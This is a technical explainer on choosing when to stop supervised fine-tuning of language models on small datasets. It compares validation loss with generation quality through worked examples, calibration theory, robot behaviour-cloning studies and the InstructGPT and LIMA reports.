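# Validation loss versus generation quality as a stopping criterion in small-data instruction tuning

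## Fine-tuning on demonstrations, validation loss and early stopping

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a pretrained language model further on prompts paired with example answers, known as demonstrations. Developers use it to turn a model that continues text into one that answers questions, or to teach an existing assistant a new task or style. Demonstrations are often scarce, with a few hundred in some projects and tens of thousands in others, so developers train on the same examples several times and must decide when to stop. They usually go by validation loss, which measures how well the model predicts demonstrations it has not trained on. They can also go by generation quality, which is how good the model's own answers are. In instruction tuning on small datasets, the two criteria often lead to different stopping times.

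### Imitation, one token at a time

A pretrained model predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) in ordinary text. Prompted with "What is the capital of France?", it may continue with a similar question about Germany (an example from the RLHF Book's chapter *Instruction Fine-Tuning*). During SFT, the model receives the question together with the answer the developer wants, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make each token of that answer more probable given the tokens before it.

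Fine-tuning on demonstrations is a case of behaviour cloning, or learning to act by predicting a demonstrator's next action. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, describe behaviour cloning as reducing imitation to supervised prediction, and they treat robot control, driving and text generation as instances of one problem. In *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025), the state is the prompt plus the tokens written so far, the action is the next token, and the policy is the model's probability distribution over next tokens.

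The model sees the prompt as context, but prompt tokens normally do not count towards the loss. *How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023) multiplies each token's loss by 1 if the token belongs to the answer and by 0 if it belongs to the prompt. Raschka gives an example in which, without this mask, a 1,000-token prompt would contribute about 95% of the terms in the loss and a 50-token answer would contribute the rest. The mask is a convention, and some evidence suggests that other weights work better. In *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization*, Chatterjee, Bhatia and colleagues (2025) trained 525 models with various weights on prompt and answer tokens. The standard weights of 0 and 1 did not give the best average across five benchmarks for any of the 15 combinations of model and dataset. Two validation losses are comparable only if both use the same mask.

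### The loss and perplexity

Validation loss is the average negative log-probability per answer token over the held-out demonstrations:

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i} \log p_\theta\left(y_{i,t} \mid x_i,\, y_{i,1},\dots,y_{i,t-1}\right)$$

Here $x_i$ is a held-out prompt, $y_{i,t}$ is the $t$-th token of its demonstration, $T_i$ is the length of that demonstration, $p_\theta$ is the probability the model assigns, and $N$ is the total number of answer tokens. Since the average runs over tokens, a 500-token answer weighs ten times as much as a 50-token one. Perplexity is the exponential of this loss, $\exp(L)$, so it ranks checkpoints in the same order. Perplexity also depends on how text is split into tokens (Hugging Face's guide *Perplexity of fixed-length models*). This matters when comparing different models, but not when comparing two checkpoints of the same model.

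Suppose the held-out prompt is the question about France, and the demonstration has three tokens: "Paris", a full stop, and a marker that ends the answer.

| Token | Probability from the model | Negative natural log |
|---|---|---|
| "Paris" | 0.25 | 1.386 |
| Full stop | 0.50 | 0.693 |
| End of answer | 0.80 | 0.223 |

The logs add up to 2.303. Dividing by three gives a loss of 0.768, whose exponential is a perplexity of 2.15, roughly the uncertainty of an even choice between two tokens.

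More than half of the loss comes from "Paris". This could be harmless, since the model may have put most of its probability on "The", as the start of "The capital of France is Paris." The loss is the same as if that probability had gone to the start of a wrong answer. *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design* (2026) writes the SFT objective as a comparison with a target that assigns probability 1 to the demonstrated token and 0 to every other token.

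### Teacher forcing

To score the full stop in this example, the evaluation code feeds the model the prompt and the word "Paris", even if the model would have written something else. Researchers call this teacher forcing, a method that *Bridging the Training-Inference Gap in LLMs by Leveraging Self-Generated Tokens* (2024) credits to Williams and Zipser in 1989. When the model generates an answer for a user, the software instead picks a token from the model's distribution, appends it to the context and repeats the process, so every later token depends on the model's own earlier ones. If the first token is "The", validation loss doesn't measure how well the model continues from there.

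Exposure bias is the possibility that a model trained only to continue reference text will handle its own text badly, with early mistakes leading to more. *Generalization in Generation* (2019) explains that feeding in the true context follows directly from maximum-likelihood training, because the chain rule writes the probability of a sequence as a product of each token's probability given its true predecessors. Exposure bias is then a failure to generalise by some measure other than likelihood, usually an unstated one. On that reading, held-out loss and answer quality are separate tests, and a model can do well on one and badly on the other.

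The classical worst-case bound for behaviour cloning, which Foster and colleagues restate, limits the lost reward to the product of the largest possible reward, the number of steps, and the average error rate per step on the demonstrator's own path. In the worst case, a 1% error rate over a 100-step task can therefore lose the whole reward. Their own analysis gives more favourable guarantees for behaviour cloning with the logarithmic loss, which SFT uses. These guarantees do not worsen with length, provided that the total reward stays within a fixed range and the class of models is not too complex for the amount of data. Their main results also assume that some model in the class reproduces the demonstrator exactly. Fine-tuning a network with billions of weights on a few hundred demonstrations does not obviously meet these conditions. The guarantees also show only that accurate imitation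 ensures good behaviour, not that a model with a high loss will behave badly.

*Self-Rewarding PPO* (2025) contrasts SFT with reinforcement learning, which avoids the mismatch by training on answers the model has sampled. But reinforcement learning needs a reward for those answers, and a developer with only demonstrations does not have one ready.

### Epochs, checkpoints and the learning rate

An epoch is one full pass over the training examples. With 1,000 demonstrations in batches of 32, an epoch is about 31 weight updates, so even ten epochs make a short run. A checkpoint is a copy of the model saved during training. OpenAI's guide *Supervised fine-tuning* documents a service, which the company is now winding down, that saves a checkpoint after each epoch, keeps the last three and can report a validation loss for each. The guide recommends these checkpoints for cases where a model improves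 early and then memorises the dataset.

The learning rate sets the size of each update. According to the RLHF Book, it commonly rises over a small fraction of the steps and then falls linearly, and its peak is much lower than in pretraining. For the open model OLMo 2, the peak was 0.00001 in fine-tuning and 0.0003 in pretraining.

This decay makes checkpoints hard to compare, because the third epoch of a fifteen-epoch run is not equivalent to a finished three-epoch run. In *VLA Adaptation with Real and Simulated Data*, Kripner and Straka (2026) fine-tuned a robot-control model by behaviour cloning to move a chess king between two named squares, and tested each version in 1,000 simulated trials. In one run on 10,000 demonstrations at a constant learning rate, a checkpoint nine tenths of the way through succeeded in 29% of trials. Finishing the run at the same rate raised success to 49%, while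 lowering the rate to zero over the last tenth raised it to 60%. A difference between a mid-run checkpoint and a final one may therefore come from the decay rather than the number of epochs.

### The classical rule for stopping

Early stopping is much older than language-model fine-tuning. In 1998 Prechelt, in *Early Stopping*, set out the basic version in four steps:

1. Split the data into a training set and a validation set, for instance two to one.
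2. Train on the training set only, and compute the validation error now and then, say after every fifth epoch.
3. Stop as soon as the validation error is higher than at the previous check.
4. Keep the weights from that previous check.

Early stopping works because one kind of error falls during training while another rises. Early on, the network has learned little, and its error comes mostly from fitting the data too crudely. This error shrinks as training continues. Meanwhile, the weights grow larger and more varied, the network fits accidents of its particular training set, and the error from this rises. Total error on new examples is lowest somewhere in the middle. The validation examples stand in for new ones, so the error on them shows roughly where that minimum is.

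Real validation curves can have many local minima. Prechelt shows one with 16 before severe overfitting begins at about epoch 400. Its lowest point was at epoch 205, but stopping shortly after the first deep dip at epoch 45 would have given a validation error only 1.1% higher. He therefore also tested rules that wait longer before stopping. One of them stops when the validation error exceeds its lowest value so far by a set percentage. With a 5% threshold, a run whose lowest loss was 1.50 would stop once its loss passed 1.575. Over 1,296 training runs on 12 problems, the slower rules reduced error on new data by about 4% and took about four times as long.

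Early stopping should be most useful when data is scarce. Amari, Murata and colleagues (1995) analysed networks trained with a loss closely related to the one above, and found that early stopping gains little when examples are very plentiful but lowers the error on new data when they are not. These results all concern the error that the stopping rule monitors. Prechelt's networks read a fixed set of inputs and gave one set of outputs, such as a diagnosis, so validation tested them on the task they would be used for. An SFT model, however, is used to write whole answers, predicting each token from those it has already generated.

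Current software still makes the old rule easy to apply to language models. The early-stopping tool in Hugging Face's *Callbacks* ends training when a chosen metric has not improved for a set number of evaluations, and the worked example in Hugging Face's *Trainer features* keeps only the checkpoint with the lowest perplexity. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning best practices* instead bases the number of epochs on the model's outputs, advising one or two more if the model does not follow the training data closely enough and one or two fewer if its answers have become less diverse than expected.

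### Four ways to measure the answers

Anyone who wants to stop by generation quality has to measure it, and each available method has a flaw that matters for choosing checkpoints.

Human preference is the most direct measure of generation quality. People read two answers to a prompt and pick the better one, but this is slow, and people disagree. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT, reports that trained labellers agreed with one another 73% of the time. The labellers also had to guess what the customer wanted, because they had not written the prompts.

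A reward model is a network trained on such comparisons to score answers automatically, which makes it practical to run on every checkpoint. Its scores reflect the labellers' disagreements as well as the model's own errors. The reward models of Ouyang and colleagues predicted the choices of labellers whose comparisons were not in the training data with about 70% accuracy. If a developer trains a model hard to raise the score, the score can go up without the answers getting better. This risk is far smaller when the score is used only to pick one checkpoint out of a dozen, though the reward model's errors remain.

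An LLM judge is a general-purpose language model that compares or grades answers. Chatterjee and colleagues use two common set-ups. In AlpacaEval, the judge compares a model's answers to 805 prompts with those of an older OpenAI model. In MT-Bench, it grades answers in 80 two-turn conversations from 1 to 10. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) found in *LIMA* that GPT-4 agreed with human raters 78–79% of the time, about as often as the raters agreed with each other. That figure comes from 50 comparisons between different systems, which differ much more than neighbouring checkpoints of one model. The main worry is bias in the judge. If it gives long answers higher scores and later checkpoints write longer answers, the score rises for that reason alone.

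A program can check correctness without subjective judgment, by comparing the answer with a known solution or testing whether it obeys a verifiable instruction such as a word limit. But most requests have no single correct answer. In the customer prompts that Ouyang and colleagues sampled, classification and question answering made up about 18%, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%.

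### When the two signals disagree

The problem is easier to see in robotics, because a robot either completes its task or fails. In *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation* (2021), the best policy for one task succeeded 80.7% of the time, while the policy with the lowest validation loss succeeded 2.7% of the time. Adding validation data did not help. In Kripner and Straka's runs on 100 demonstrations, validation loss was lowest at about 2,000 updates, when the robot never succeeded. By the end, the loss had more than doubled, and the robot succeeded in 10% of trials. *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* (2026) tested a physical arm and found that held-out error fell and success rose as the number of training episodes grew. But among checkpoints trained on the same episodes, which are the ones a stopping rule has to compare, held-out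 error and success were unrelated.

One counterexample may be the closer analogy to text generation. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) reports that policies that take in a longer history, or re-plan more often, tend to do best at earlier checkpoints, though it calls its analysis preliminary. A language model resembles these policies because it takes in everything written so far and makes a new choice at every token. The robot results show that validation loss and task success can diverge widely in behaviour cloning, but not whether they do so for written answers.

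When a language model is fine-tuned to write answers from a small set of demonstrations, its validation loss often reaches a minimum after an epoch or two and then climbs while training loss keeps falling. This is loss overfitting, and the classical rule is to stop training at the minimum. But Ouyang and colleagues trained InstructGPT's SFT models well past that point because people preferred the results, and Zhou and colleagues chose LIMA's checkpoints by hand after finding that perplexity did not track quality. Behavioural overfitting, which a user would notice, occurs when the model's own answers to new prompts get worse. A developer who watches only the loss cannot tell whether behavioural overfitting has also occurred.

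## Why validation loss can rise while answers improve

Extra epochs can improve a model's answers while making it worse at predicting human-written ones. This can happen, for example, when the model concentrates probability on one good continuation at the expense of others that are just as good. A model's mistakes can also lead to further mistakes during generation, but validation loss doesn't measure this effect because it is computed with teacher forcing.

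### What the loss penalises

At each point in an answer, competent writers would continue in different ways. Let $p^*(y)$ be the share of them who would choose token $y$ next, and $p_\theta(y)$ the model's probability for it. The expected loss at that point is the cross-entropy between the two, which splits into two parts:

$$-\sum_y p^*(y)\log p_\theta(y) \;=\; -\sum_y p^*(y)\log p^*(y) \;+\; \sum_y p^*(y)\log\frac{p^*(y)}{p_\theta(y)}$$

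The first term on the right is the entropy of the demonstrations, the uncertainty that would remain even if we knew $p^*$ exactly. Training cannot change it. The second term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero only when the model's probabilities match the writers' frequencies. So if validation loss rises between two checkpoints, the divergence has risen, apart from noise due to the finite validation set. Developers cannot compute the two terms separately because $p^*$ is unknown. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Coverage Principle* that people use cross-entropy because they can estimate it and it is an upper bound on the divergence.

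Both sums weight each token by how often the demonstrators use it. As with "Paris" and "The" in the earlier example, a harmless preference for other wording raises the loss, and the increase can be large. Suppose a 20-token demonstration begins "Restart the router", and a checkpoint strongly prefers "Reboot", which would suit a reader just as well. If the checkpoint gives "Restart" a probability of $e^{-10}$, about 1 in 22,000, that token alone adds 10 nats to the total loss (nats are the unit of loss when the logarithms are natural). This raises the average over the 20 tokens by 0.5 nats and multiplies perplexity by 1.65.

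Putting probability on bad tokens raises validation loss only by reducing the probability of the reference wording. If a checkpoint puts 30% of its probability at every step on tokens no competent writer would use, and divides the remaining 70% in exactly the right proportions, its divergence is $-\ln 0.7$, or 0.36 nats per token. This is smaller than the penalty for preferring "Reboot", even though this checkpoint will rarely produce a sentence without an error.

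### A worked example

Suppose that every position in an answer has two equally good next tokens, A and B, that demonstrators use each half the time, and that all other tokens are bad. Two checkpoints from the same run might look like this:

| | Early checkpoint | Late checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of A | 0.35 | 0.95 |
| Probability of B | 0.35 | 0.03 |
| Probability of all bad tokens together | 0.30 | 0.02 |
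| Validation loss | 1.05 | 1.78 |
| Entropy part of the loss | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| KL part of the loss | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Chance that a 20-token sample has no bad token | 0.08% | 67% |

The early checkpoint gives tokens A and B a probability of 0.35 each, so its loss is $-\ln 0.35 \approx 1.05$ whichever one the demonstration contains. The late checkpoint gives A 0.95 and B 0.03, so its loss is 0.05 when the demonstration has A and 3.51 when it has B, an average of 1.78 if both are equally common. The chance of sampling 20 tokens without an error is $0.70^{20}$, or about 0.08%, for the early checkpoint and $0.98^{20}$, or about 67%, for the late one. The late checkpoint therefore looks badly overfitted on a loss curve, even though it is the only usable one of the two.

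This concentration of probability on few tokens is called sharpening, and repeated epochs encourage it. A small dataset usually has one answer per prompt, so the training loss keeps falling until the model gives that answer's tokens a probability close to 1. The model is then nearly certain on new prompts too, where the demonstrator may have used a different good token.

The same rise in loss can accompany a large improvement in answers or a collapse, because the model won't necessarily become certain of good tokens. A checkpoint with probability 0.169 on each of A and B, and 0.662 on bad tokens, would also have a loss of 1.78, but fewer than one in a billion of its 20-token samples would contain no bad tokens.

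The example's 30% risk at every step is too high for a usable model, because most tokens in real text are easy to predict from what precedes them. The calculation also treats the 20 positions as independent, but in practice a bad token changes the context for every token after it.

### Temperature and greedy decoding

Sampling software can also sharpen the model's probabilities. A temperature setting $T$ raises each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results to add up to 1. At $T = 0.5$, it squares each probability before rescaling, which suppresses small probabilities more than large ones.

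The effect on the early checkpoint depends on how its 0.30 probability of a bad token is divided among the bad tokens. If it is spread over 30 tokens at 0.01 each, then after squaring, A and B have 0.1225 each and every bad token has 0.0001, so the good tokens hold 98.8% of the total. About 78% of 20-token samples are then clean, up from 0.08%. The late checkpoint also improves, from 67% to over 99%, but its lead shrinks from 67 percentage points to about 21. Under greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, neither checkpoint produces a bad token, so the late checkpoint no longer has a lead.

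Low temperature works here because the probability of error is spread across many individually unlikely tokens. If all 0.30 were on one plausible mistake, sampling at temperature 0.5 would leave only about 0.2% of the early checkpoint's answers free of errors.

If sharpening alone explains the gain from extra epochs, the gain should be large when developers sample at temperature 1, smaller at low temperature, and absent under greedy decoding. If a gain remains under greedy decoding, training must have changed which token ranks first. *Beyond Temperature* (2026) reports such changes in about 38% of generation steps after hyperfitting, which is deliberate training to near-zero loss.

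Changing the temperature can also make the two criteria conflict, without any further training. Raising the late checkpoint's temperature to 3 (with its 0.02 probability of bad tokens all on one token) lowers its validation loss from 1.78 to 1.04, just below the early checkpoint's, but cuts the share of clean samples from 67% to 2%.

### The precedent from classifiers

Researchers found a similar problem in image recognition while studying calibration. A classifier is calibrated if, for example, 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence are right. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, trained a 110-layer network to sort photographs into 100 classes. Test loss and test error both dropped when the learning rate was lowered at epoch 250. The loss then rose while the error fell from 29% to 27%. Their explanation is that once a network classifies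 nearly all its training images correctly, it can reduce training loss further only by becoming more confident. In their account, the network became more accurate but less well calibrated.

*Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss* (2020) traced the entire rise in a 50-layer network's average test loss to images the network misclassified, on which it was becoming increasingly confident. The average loss on correctly classified images kept falling. The confident errors raise the average just as the $e^{-10}$ token raises a written answer's loss. They also fit a more general result, restated in *Uncertainty Calibration and its Application to Object Detection* (2023), that expected loss splits into a calibration part and a refinement part. Roughly, calibration is how closely the stated probabilities match actual frequencies, and refinement is how well they separate one case from another.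 Worsening calibration can raise the total loss even while refinement improves.

The same pattern appears when the classifier is a fine-tuned language model. *StutterStigma-TR* (2026) fine-tunes a Turkish BERT model, which processes text but does not generate it, to detect stigma about stuttering. Validation loss began to rise after the early epochs, but the validation F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, did not fall.

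*Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (2025) found something similar in ordinary language models whose validation loss rose during pretraining. Their scores on multiple-choice tests kept improving because the gap in loss between right and wrong options continued to widen. If the loss on the right option rises from 2 to 3 while the loss on the wrong one rises from 2.5 to 5, the model predicts both worse, but the gap between them grows from 0.5 to 2. The models' performance at writing code did eventually get worse, but typically later than the loss did.

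A classifier reports its top-ranked label, which amounts to greedy decoding for a single step, so sharpening its probabilities without reordering them leaves its accuracy unchanged. The two-point gain that Guo and colleagues observed must therefore have come from better rankings. In principle, a network can keep learning which answer is best after its held-out loss starts to rise, and that kind of gain would survive greedy decoding. The analogy is loose, because a photograph has one correct label, whereas a written answer involves hundreds of choices, many with more than one acceptable option, and each choice affects the next.

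Guo and colleagues also found that temperature scaling, which takes little compute, corrects much of the overconfidence. It fits a single temperature on held-out data after training and doesn't change how the model ranks its options. In an effect called post-hoc reversal, two checkpoints can swap order by loss once each has its own temperature.

### Entropy calibration in language models

Calibration needs a different definition for written text, because there are too many possible answers to check each one's probability against a frequency. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) compares a model's average log loss on human text with its entropy, which measures the model's uncertainty and is its average log loss on text it has sampled itself. The model is calibrated if the two are equal.

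Both checkpoints in the worked example fail this test. If the probability of a bad token is split equally among 30 tokens, the early checkpoint has an entropy of 2.12 and a loss of 1.05, so its predictions are too uncertain. The late checkpoint has an entropy of 0.30 and a loss of 1.78, so its predictions are too certain.

Cao and colleagues tested four families of models, the largest with about 70 billion parameters, on Wikipedia passages, short stories and programming solutions. Models that had only been pretrained resembled the early checkpoint. Their entropy exceeded their log loss, and the gap grew as the text got longer. Cao and colleagues suggest that this happens because human language contains many rare words and ideas, and a model has to reserve some probability for each. The model eventually samples one in the wrong place, and having that token in the context makes its next predictions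 less certain. Scale helps very little with prose. If miscalibration shrinks with the tenth root of the amount of data, which is within the range they report for prose, reducing it tenfold takes ten billion times as much data. Scale helps more with code, where rare items make up less of the total.

Instruction-tuned versions of these models had lower entropy and higher log loss, and the largest had become too certain. Lowering the temperature of the pretrained models from 1 to 0.8 also reduced entropy and raised log loss. This is good evidence that turning a pretrained model into an assistant involves sharpening its predictions, and that users get coherent long answers partly because of it. It is weaker evidence about the effect of training for more epochs, because Cao and colleagues compared finished models from several developers, which used different tuning recipes, and measured loss on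 stories and encyclopedia articles rather than on held-out demonstrations. They themselves call for more controlled instruction-tuning experiments.

They also treat log loss as a measure of diversity, since a model can only score well by covering everything that people write. On this view, the rise in validation loss reflects a real reduction in diversity, because the late checkpoint has nearly stopped using B. This matters little if A and B are synonyms, but it matters more if they are two approaches to a proof or two plots for a story. Cao and colleagues prove that, in principle, better text does not require a higher loss. Given an accurate predictor of how uncertain the rest of the text will be after each candidate token, a procedure can calibrate the model's entropy without raising its log loss, though it takes far too much computation to run.

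### How errors compound

The rare token that derails a story is an example of what language-model researchers call exposure bias. Robotics researchers Ross and Bagnell (2010) analysed the same problem in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*. They observed that a learner's actions influence the situations it later faces, which breaks the usual assumption that training and test data come from the same source.

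Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, express the classical worst-case bound as a count of mistakes. A learner that errs with probability $\epsilon$ per step in situations the demonstrator reaches can make as many as $T^2\epsilon$ mistakes over $T$ steps in situations it reaches itself. One factor of $T$ arises because the learner can err at any step, and the other because a single mistake can cause mistakes at every remaining step. The paper cites a sequence-prediction problem where the number of mistakes does grow quadratically with $T$ while errors are rare. By that problem's formula, a model that averages 1 mistake per 100 steps when it reads the correct previous output makes about 29 when it reads its own.

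How much damage a mistake does depends on whether the learner can recover from it. A clumsy word in an essay usually has little effect on what follows, while a wrong figure in the second line of a calculation may make every later line wrong. Ross and colleagues proposed letting the learner act, asking the demonstrator what to do in the resulting situations, and adding those corrections to the training data. Ordinary SFT data contains few such corrections because demonstrators rarely write a mistake and then repair it.

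This worry remains despite the favourable guarantees for behaviour cloning with the logarithmic loss. Foster and colleagues show that when the demonstrator always acts the same way in a given situation, the lost reward can be kept proportional to length, even if every step carries its own reward. If the demonstrator varies, as people who write answers do, the lost reward grows quadratically in the worst case unless a further condition holds, similar to being able to recover from a bad action. In their simplified experiments on text generation, performance was largely independent of length, though they describe these results as more nuanced than the ones from simulated walking and video games.

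Compounding, combined with sharpening, predicts that answers will improve after the loss minimum. Alone, it suggests only that answers will be worse than the loss implies, which could be true of every checkpoint. A late checkpoint samples fewer stray tokens, so it stays in contexts that resemble the demonstrations, where its predictions are more reliable. The gap between 0.08% and 67% in the worked example would then understate the benefit for long answers, because the early checkpoint's first bad token makes a second more likely. This is a plausible explanation for the InstructGPT and LIMA observations, but none of these papers tests it by following an SFT model from epoch to epoch.

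Feedback also makes checkpoints noisy. Block, Foster and colleagues (2023), in *Butterfly Effects of SGD Noise*, trained networks to imitate a simulated two-legged walker from 1,000 demonstrations of 1,000 steps each, enough data that validation loss showed no overfitting. The loss declined smoothly, but the reward swung wildly, even between checkpoints one weight update apart. Random variation in each update caused the swings. Its effect is negligible for a single prediction but grows when the policy acts on its own outputs a thousand times. The paper includes a constructed example in which the lost reward grows exponentially with the number of steps while the loss stays small.

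Block and colleagues saw a related effect in a 270-million-parameter model trained on simple children's stories. Under greedy decoding, neighbouring checkpoints continued the same opening with different plots. They measured how much the continuations differed but did not score their quality, so the result shows instability but not whether any of the continuations were bad. In every walking task they tried, a running average of the weights, larger batches and a decaying learning rate each reduced the swings. The learning-rate result fits the benefit that Kripner and Straka got from lowering the rate at the end of a run. A small difference between two neighbouring SFT checkpoints may likewise be an accident of the last few updates.

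### When the model gets many attempts

Everything so far concerns a single answer. Developers also use models by drawing $N$ answers and keeping the best one, a method known as Best-of-N, and this changes what they should want from a checkpoint. Chen and colleagues show that success then depends on coverage, meaning that the model gives good answers enough probability for one of them to turn up. They measure the failure of coverage as the share of reference answers $y$ to a prompt $x$ for which

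$$\frac{p^*(y \mid x)}{p_\theta(y \mid x)} \ge N$$

KL divergence is the average of the logarithm of this ratio, so a few answers with enormous ratios can dominate it, while the coverage measure counts each of them only once. Suppose demonstrators give a certain unusual response once in 1,000 times. A set of 500 demonstrations has a 61% chance of not containing that response, and a model fitted exactly to a set without it gives it zero probability. The divergence is then infinite, even though the model misses only 0.1% of answers. With a few hundred demonstrations, such gaps are inevitable, and they can raise validation loss without affecting most of what the model writes.

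Coverage can also get worse while the loss improves. On a graph-reasoning task, Chen and colleagues found that divergence fell steadily during training while coverage at large $N$ could get worse, so the checkpoint with the lowest divergence was not the best one for repeated sampling. The late checkpoint in the worked example has the same weakness. For a typical 20-token reference, the ratio above is about 1,250 at the early checkpoint and 2.7 billion at the late one. The late checkpoint is better for a developer who wants one reliable answer, but the early one may be better for a developer who plans to draw hundreds of answers and filter them. Coverage is a strict measure because it treats a synonym as a different answer. For reasoning tasks, Chen and colleagues suggest a looser version based only on the final answer.

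They also propose selecting checkpoints by a tournament. The developer compares each checkpoint with every rival and counts the held-out answers to which the rival gives at least $N$ times as much probability. The developer then picks the checkpoint whose highest count is lowest. The method needs only the held-out demonstrations and the probabilities already computed for the loss, and each answer changes a count by at most one, which limits its influence on the result. However, the method's guarantees concern coverage, so it suits repeated sampling better than a chat assistant that answers once.

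### What robot experiments add

Robot experiments are useful here because they record validation loss and task success along the same run. *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation* reports that on one task the best policy succeeded 80.7% of the time, while the policy with the lowest validation loss succeeded 2.7% of the time. On a harder task, where two arms pass a hammer between them, the rates were 64.0% and 0.7%. The loss usually reached its minimum between epochs 100 and 300, but the best success rates came much later, often while the loss was still rising. Across the paper's simulated tasks, selecting by validation loss gave policies 10% to 100% worse than the best checkpoint.

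Choosing the last checkpoint instead also gave a score well below the best. Part of that gap arises because the highest of dozens of noisy scores is biased upward, but this bias cannot explain a difference as large as that between 2.7% and 80.7%.

These policies output several candidate movements, each with a spread around it. At test time the researchers replaced the learned spread with a tiny fixed value, which resembles sampling at a very low temperature. Sharpening in the form of a narrower spread therefore cannot explain why success kept rising. The policies must have learned better movements, or better odds of choosing among them, after the loss minimum.

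*Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* adds a case where the loss measures something other than the final output. Two of the policy types it studies produce an action by starting from random noise and removing it in stages. Their loss measures how well they remove noise from demonstrations, at every noise level from slight to severe. During training, the held-out loss rose two- to five-fold, while the error of their final actions stayed level with few demonstrations and fell by up to 29% with many. Early stopping on the loss would have ended each of these runs at a tenth of its planned length. The two measures agreed for a third policy type, whose loss directly measures action error. The study tested only final checkpoints on the physical arm, so it does not show that success rose as action error fell.

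It also found that the arm most often failed by never leaving its resting position, which ended 96% of trials for one policy. Held-out demonstrations could not reveal this failure, because demonstrators always move. Recordings often begin with a moment of stillness, so a policy inclined to stay still even predicts those frames well. A language model that repeats the same sentence until it reaches its output limit fails in a comparable way. Demonstrations do not contain such loops, so validation loss does not test whether the model can get out of one.

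### Five meanings of "overfitting"

When people say that a fine-tuned model has overfitted, they may mean any of five things, and each needs its own measurement.

| Meaning | Measurement that would detect it |
|---|---|
| Held-out loss rises | Validation loss at every checkpoint, with the same examples and the same prompt mask |
| The model recites training text | A search of its answers to new prompts for long exact phrases from the training set |
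| Answers to similar prompts get worse | Human, judge or correctness scores on new prompts from the same source |
| Behaviour outside the training domain gets worse | Scores on unrelated tasks, compared with the model before fine-tuning |
| Variety narrows | Many samples per prompt at a fixed temperature, compared for distinct wordings and distinct solutions |

The worked example shows loss overfitting without behavioural overfitting, and a severe drop in variety. It is impossible to tell whether the example involves recitation, because a model can be very confident in a phrase that appears nowhere in its training data.

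Human answers also contain stock phrases, so the rate of copying is hard to interpret without running the same search on held-out demonstrations. Quality and variety scores both depend on temperature, and a developer who tests checkpoints only under greedy decoding will miss any gain that comes from sharpening.

Published accounts often infer memorization from a rise in validation loss. *Knowledge Distillation from Large Reasoning Models to Compact Student Models* (2026) describes a model fine-tuned on a few hundred mathematics problems. Its validation loss fell to 0.374 at iteration 200, then rose to 0.826 by iteration 1,000. The paper attributes the rise to a shift from general reasoning patterns to copying exact token sequences from the training set. That may be right, but the model would produce the same curve if it became more confident in its own correct solutions. Comparing its solutions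 with the training text would help distinguish the two explanations.

A model can also recite training text at the loss minimum. *Vectorizing Classical Tamil* (2026) trained a small model to write commentary on verses and, following the classical rule, went back to epoch 4, where held-out loss was lowest. Of the five held-out outputs the researchers inspected, four began with the same phrase, although the verses were different. The outputs also contained long passages copied exactly from the training corpus, often from commentary on unrelated verses. Five outputs are a small sample, and the model's high loss shows that it had learned little about new verses at any epoch.

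## What the builders of InstructGPT, LIMA and later small-data models reported

The best-known evidence that answers keep improving after validation loss starts to rise comes from OpenAI's InstructGPT paper and Meta's LIMA paper. InstructGPT covers the effect in a few sentences, and LIMA covers it in a short appendix with one figure. Both teams set out to build assistants, not to test stopping rules, and their papers omit details that such a test would need.

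### InstructGPT's sixteen epochs

The InstructGPT demonstrations covered about 13,000 training prompts. Some came from OpenAI's customers, and the company's contractors wrote the rest. Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 models of three sizes, from 1.3 billion to 175 billion parameters, on this data for 16 epochs. The learning rate followed a cosine curve down to a tenth of its peak. To guard against overfitting, they used residual dropout of 0.2, which randomly zeroes a fifth of the values that each layer adds to the model's internal representation. The two smaller models trained in batches of 32, so an epoch took about 400 updates and the whole run about 6,500. The largest model trained in batches of 8, for about 26,000 updates.

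InstructGPT's supervised fine-tuned (SFT) models overfitted on validation loss after one epoch, but training for more epochs raised both reward-model scores and human preference ratings. The team therefore chose its final SFT models by reward-model score, which it had found to predict human preferences better than validation loss did.

The team's data split makes this more credible. No customer had prompts in both the training and validation sets. The team also removed prompts that shared a long opening with another prompt and took at most 200 from any one customer. Near-copies of training prompts are therefore unlikely to explain the higher scores. The reward model was also scoring text similar to its training data, which consisted mostly of comparisons between answers from SFT models.

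The same team trained the reward model for only one epoch, because its validation loss clearly got worse with more. Validation loss showed overfitting in both models, but the team stopped early only for the reward model. Going by loss makes sense there, because a reward model's validation loss measures how well it predicts labellers' choices, which is what the model is trained to do.

### Gaps in the InstructGPT report

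Ouyang and colleagues give no curve or effect size for the extra epochs, so readers can't tell how strongly people preferred the 16-epoch answers or whether most of the gain had arrived by the fourth epoch. The paper does plot reward-model score against training length for two comparison models trained on public datasets. Each model saw about a million examples without repeats, so the curves show the effect of more data rather than more passes over the same data.

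The learning rate is a possible confounder. In a 16-epoch cosine schedule, the rate is still at 99% of its peak after the first epoch and falls to 10% by the end. Comparing those two checkpoints would mix the effect of more passes with the effect of the decay, which helped on its own in Kripner and Straka's robot runs. The team chose the number of epochs by geometric search, which tries values that grow by a constant factor, such as 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16. If each value had its own run with a full decay, the comparison avoided this problem. The paper doesn't list the values, so 16 may have been the largest tried, and the best number could be higher.

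Sampling temperature also matters. The team sampled the InstructGPT answers in the paper's appendix at temperature 1, but used 0.7 for plain GPT-3 because that model performs poorly at high temperatures. If labellers also read temperature-1 samples when they compared epochs, some of the gain from later epochs may have come from a sharper output distribution.

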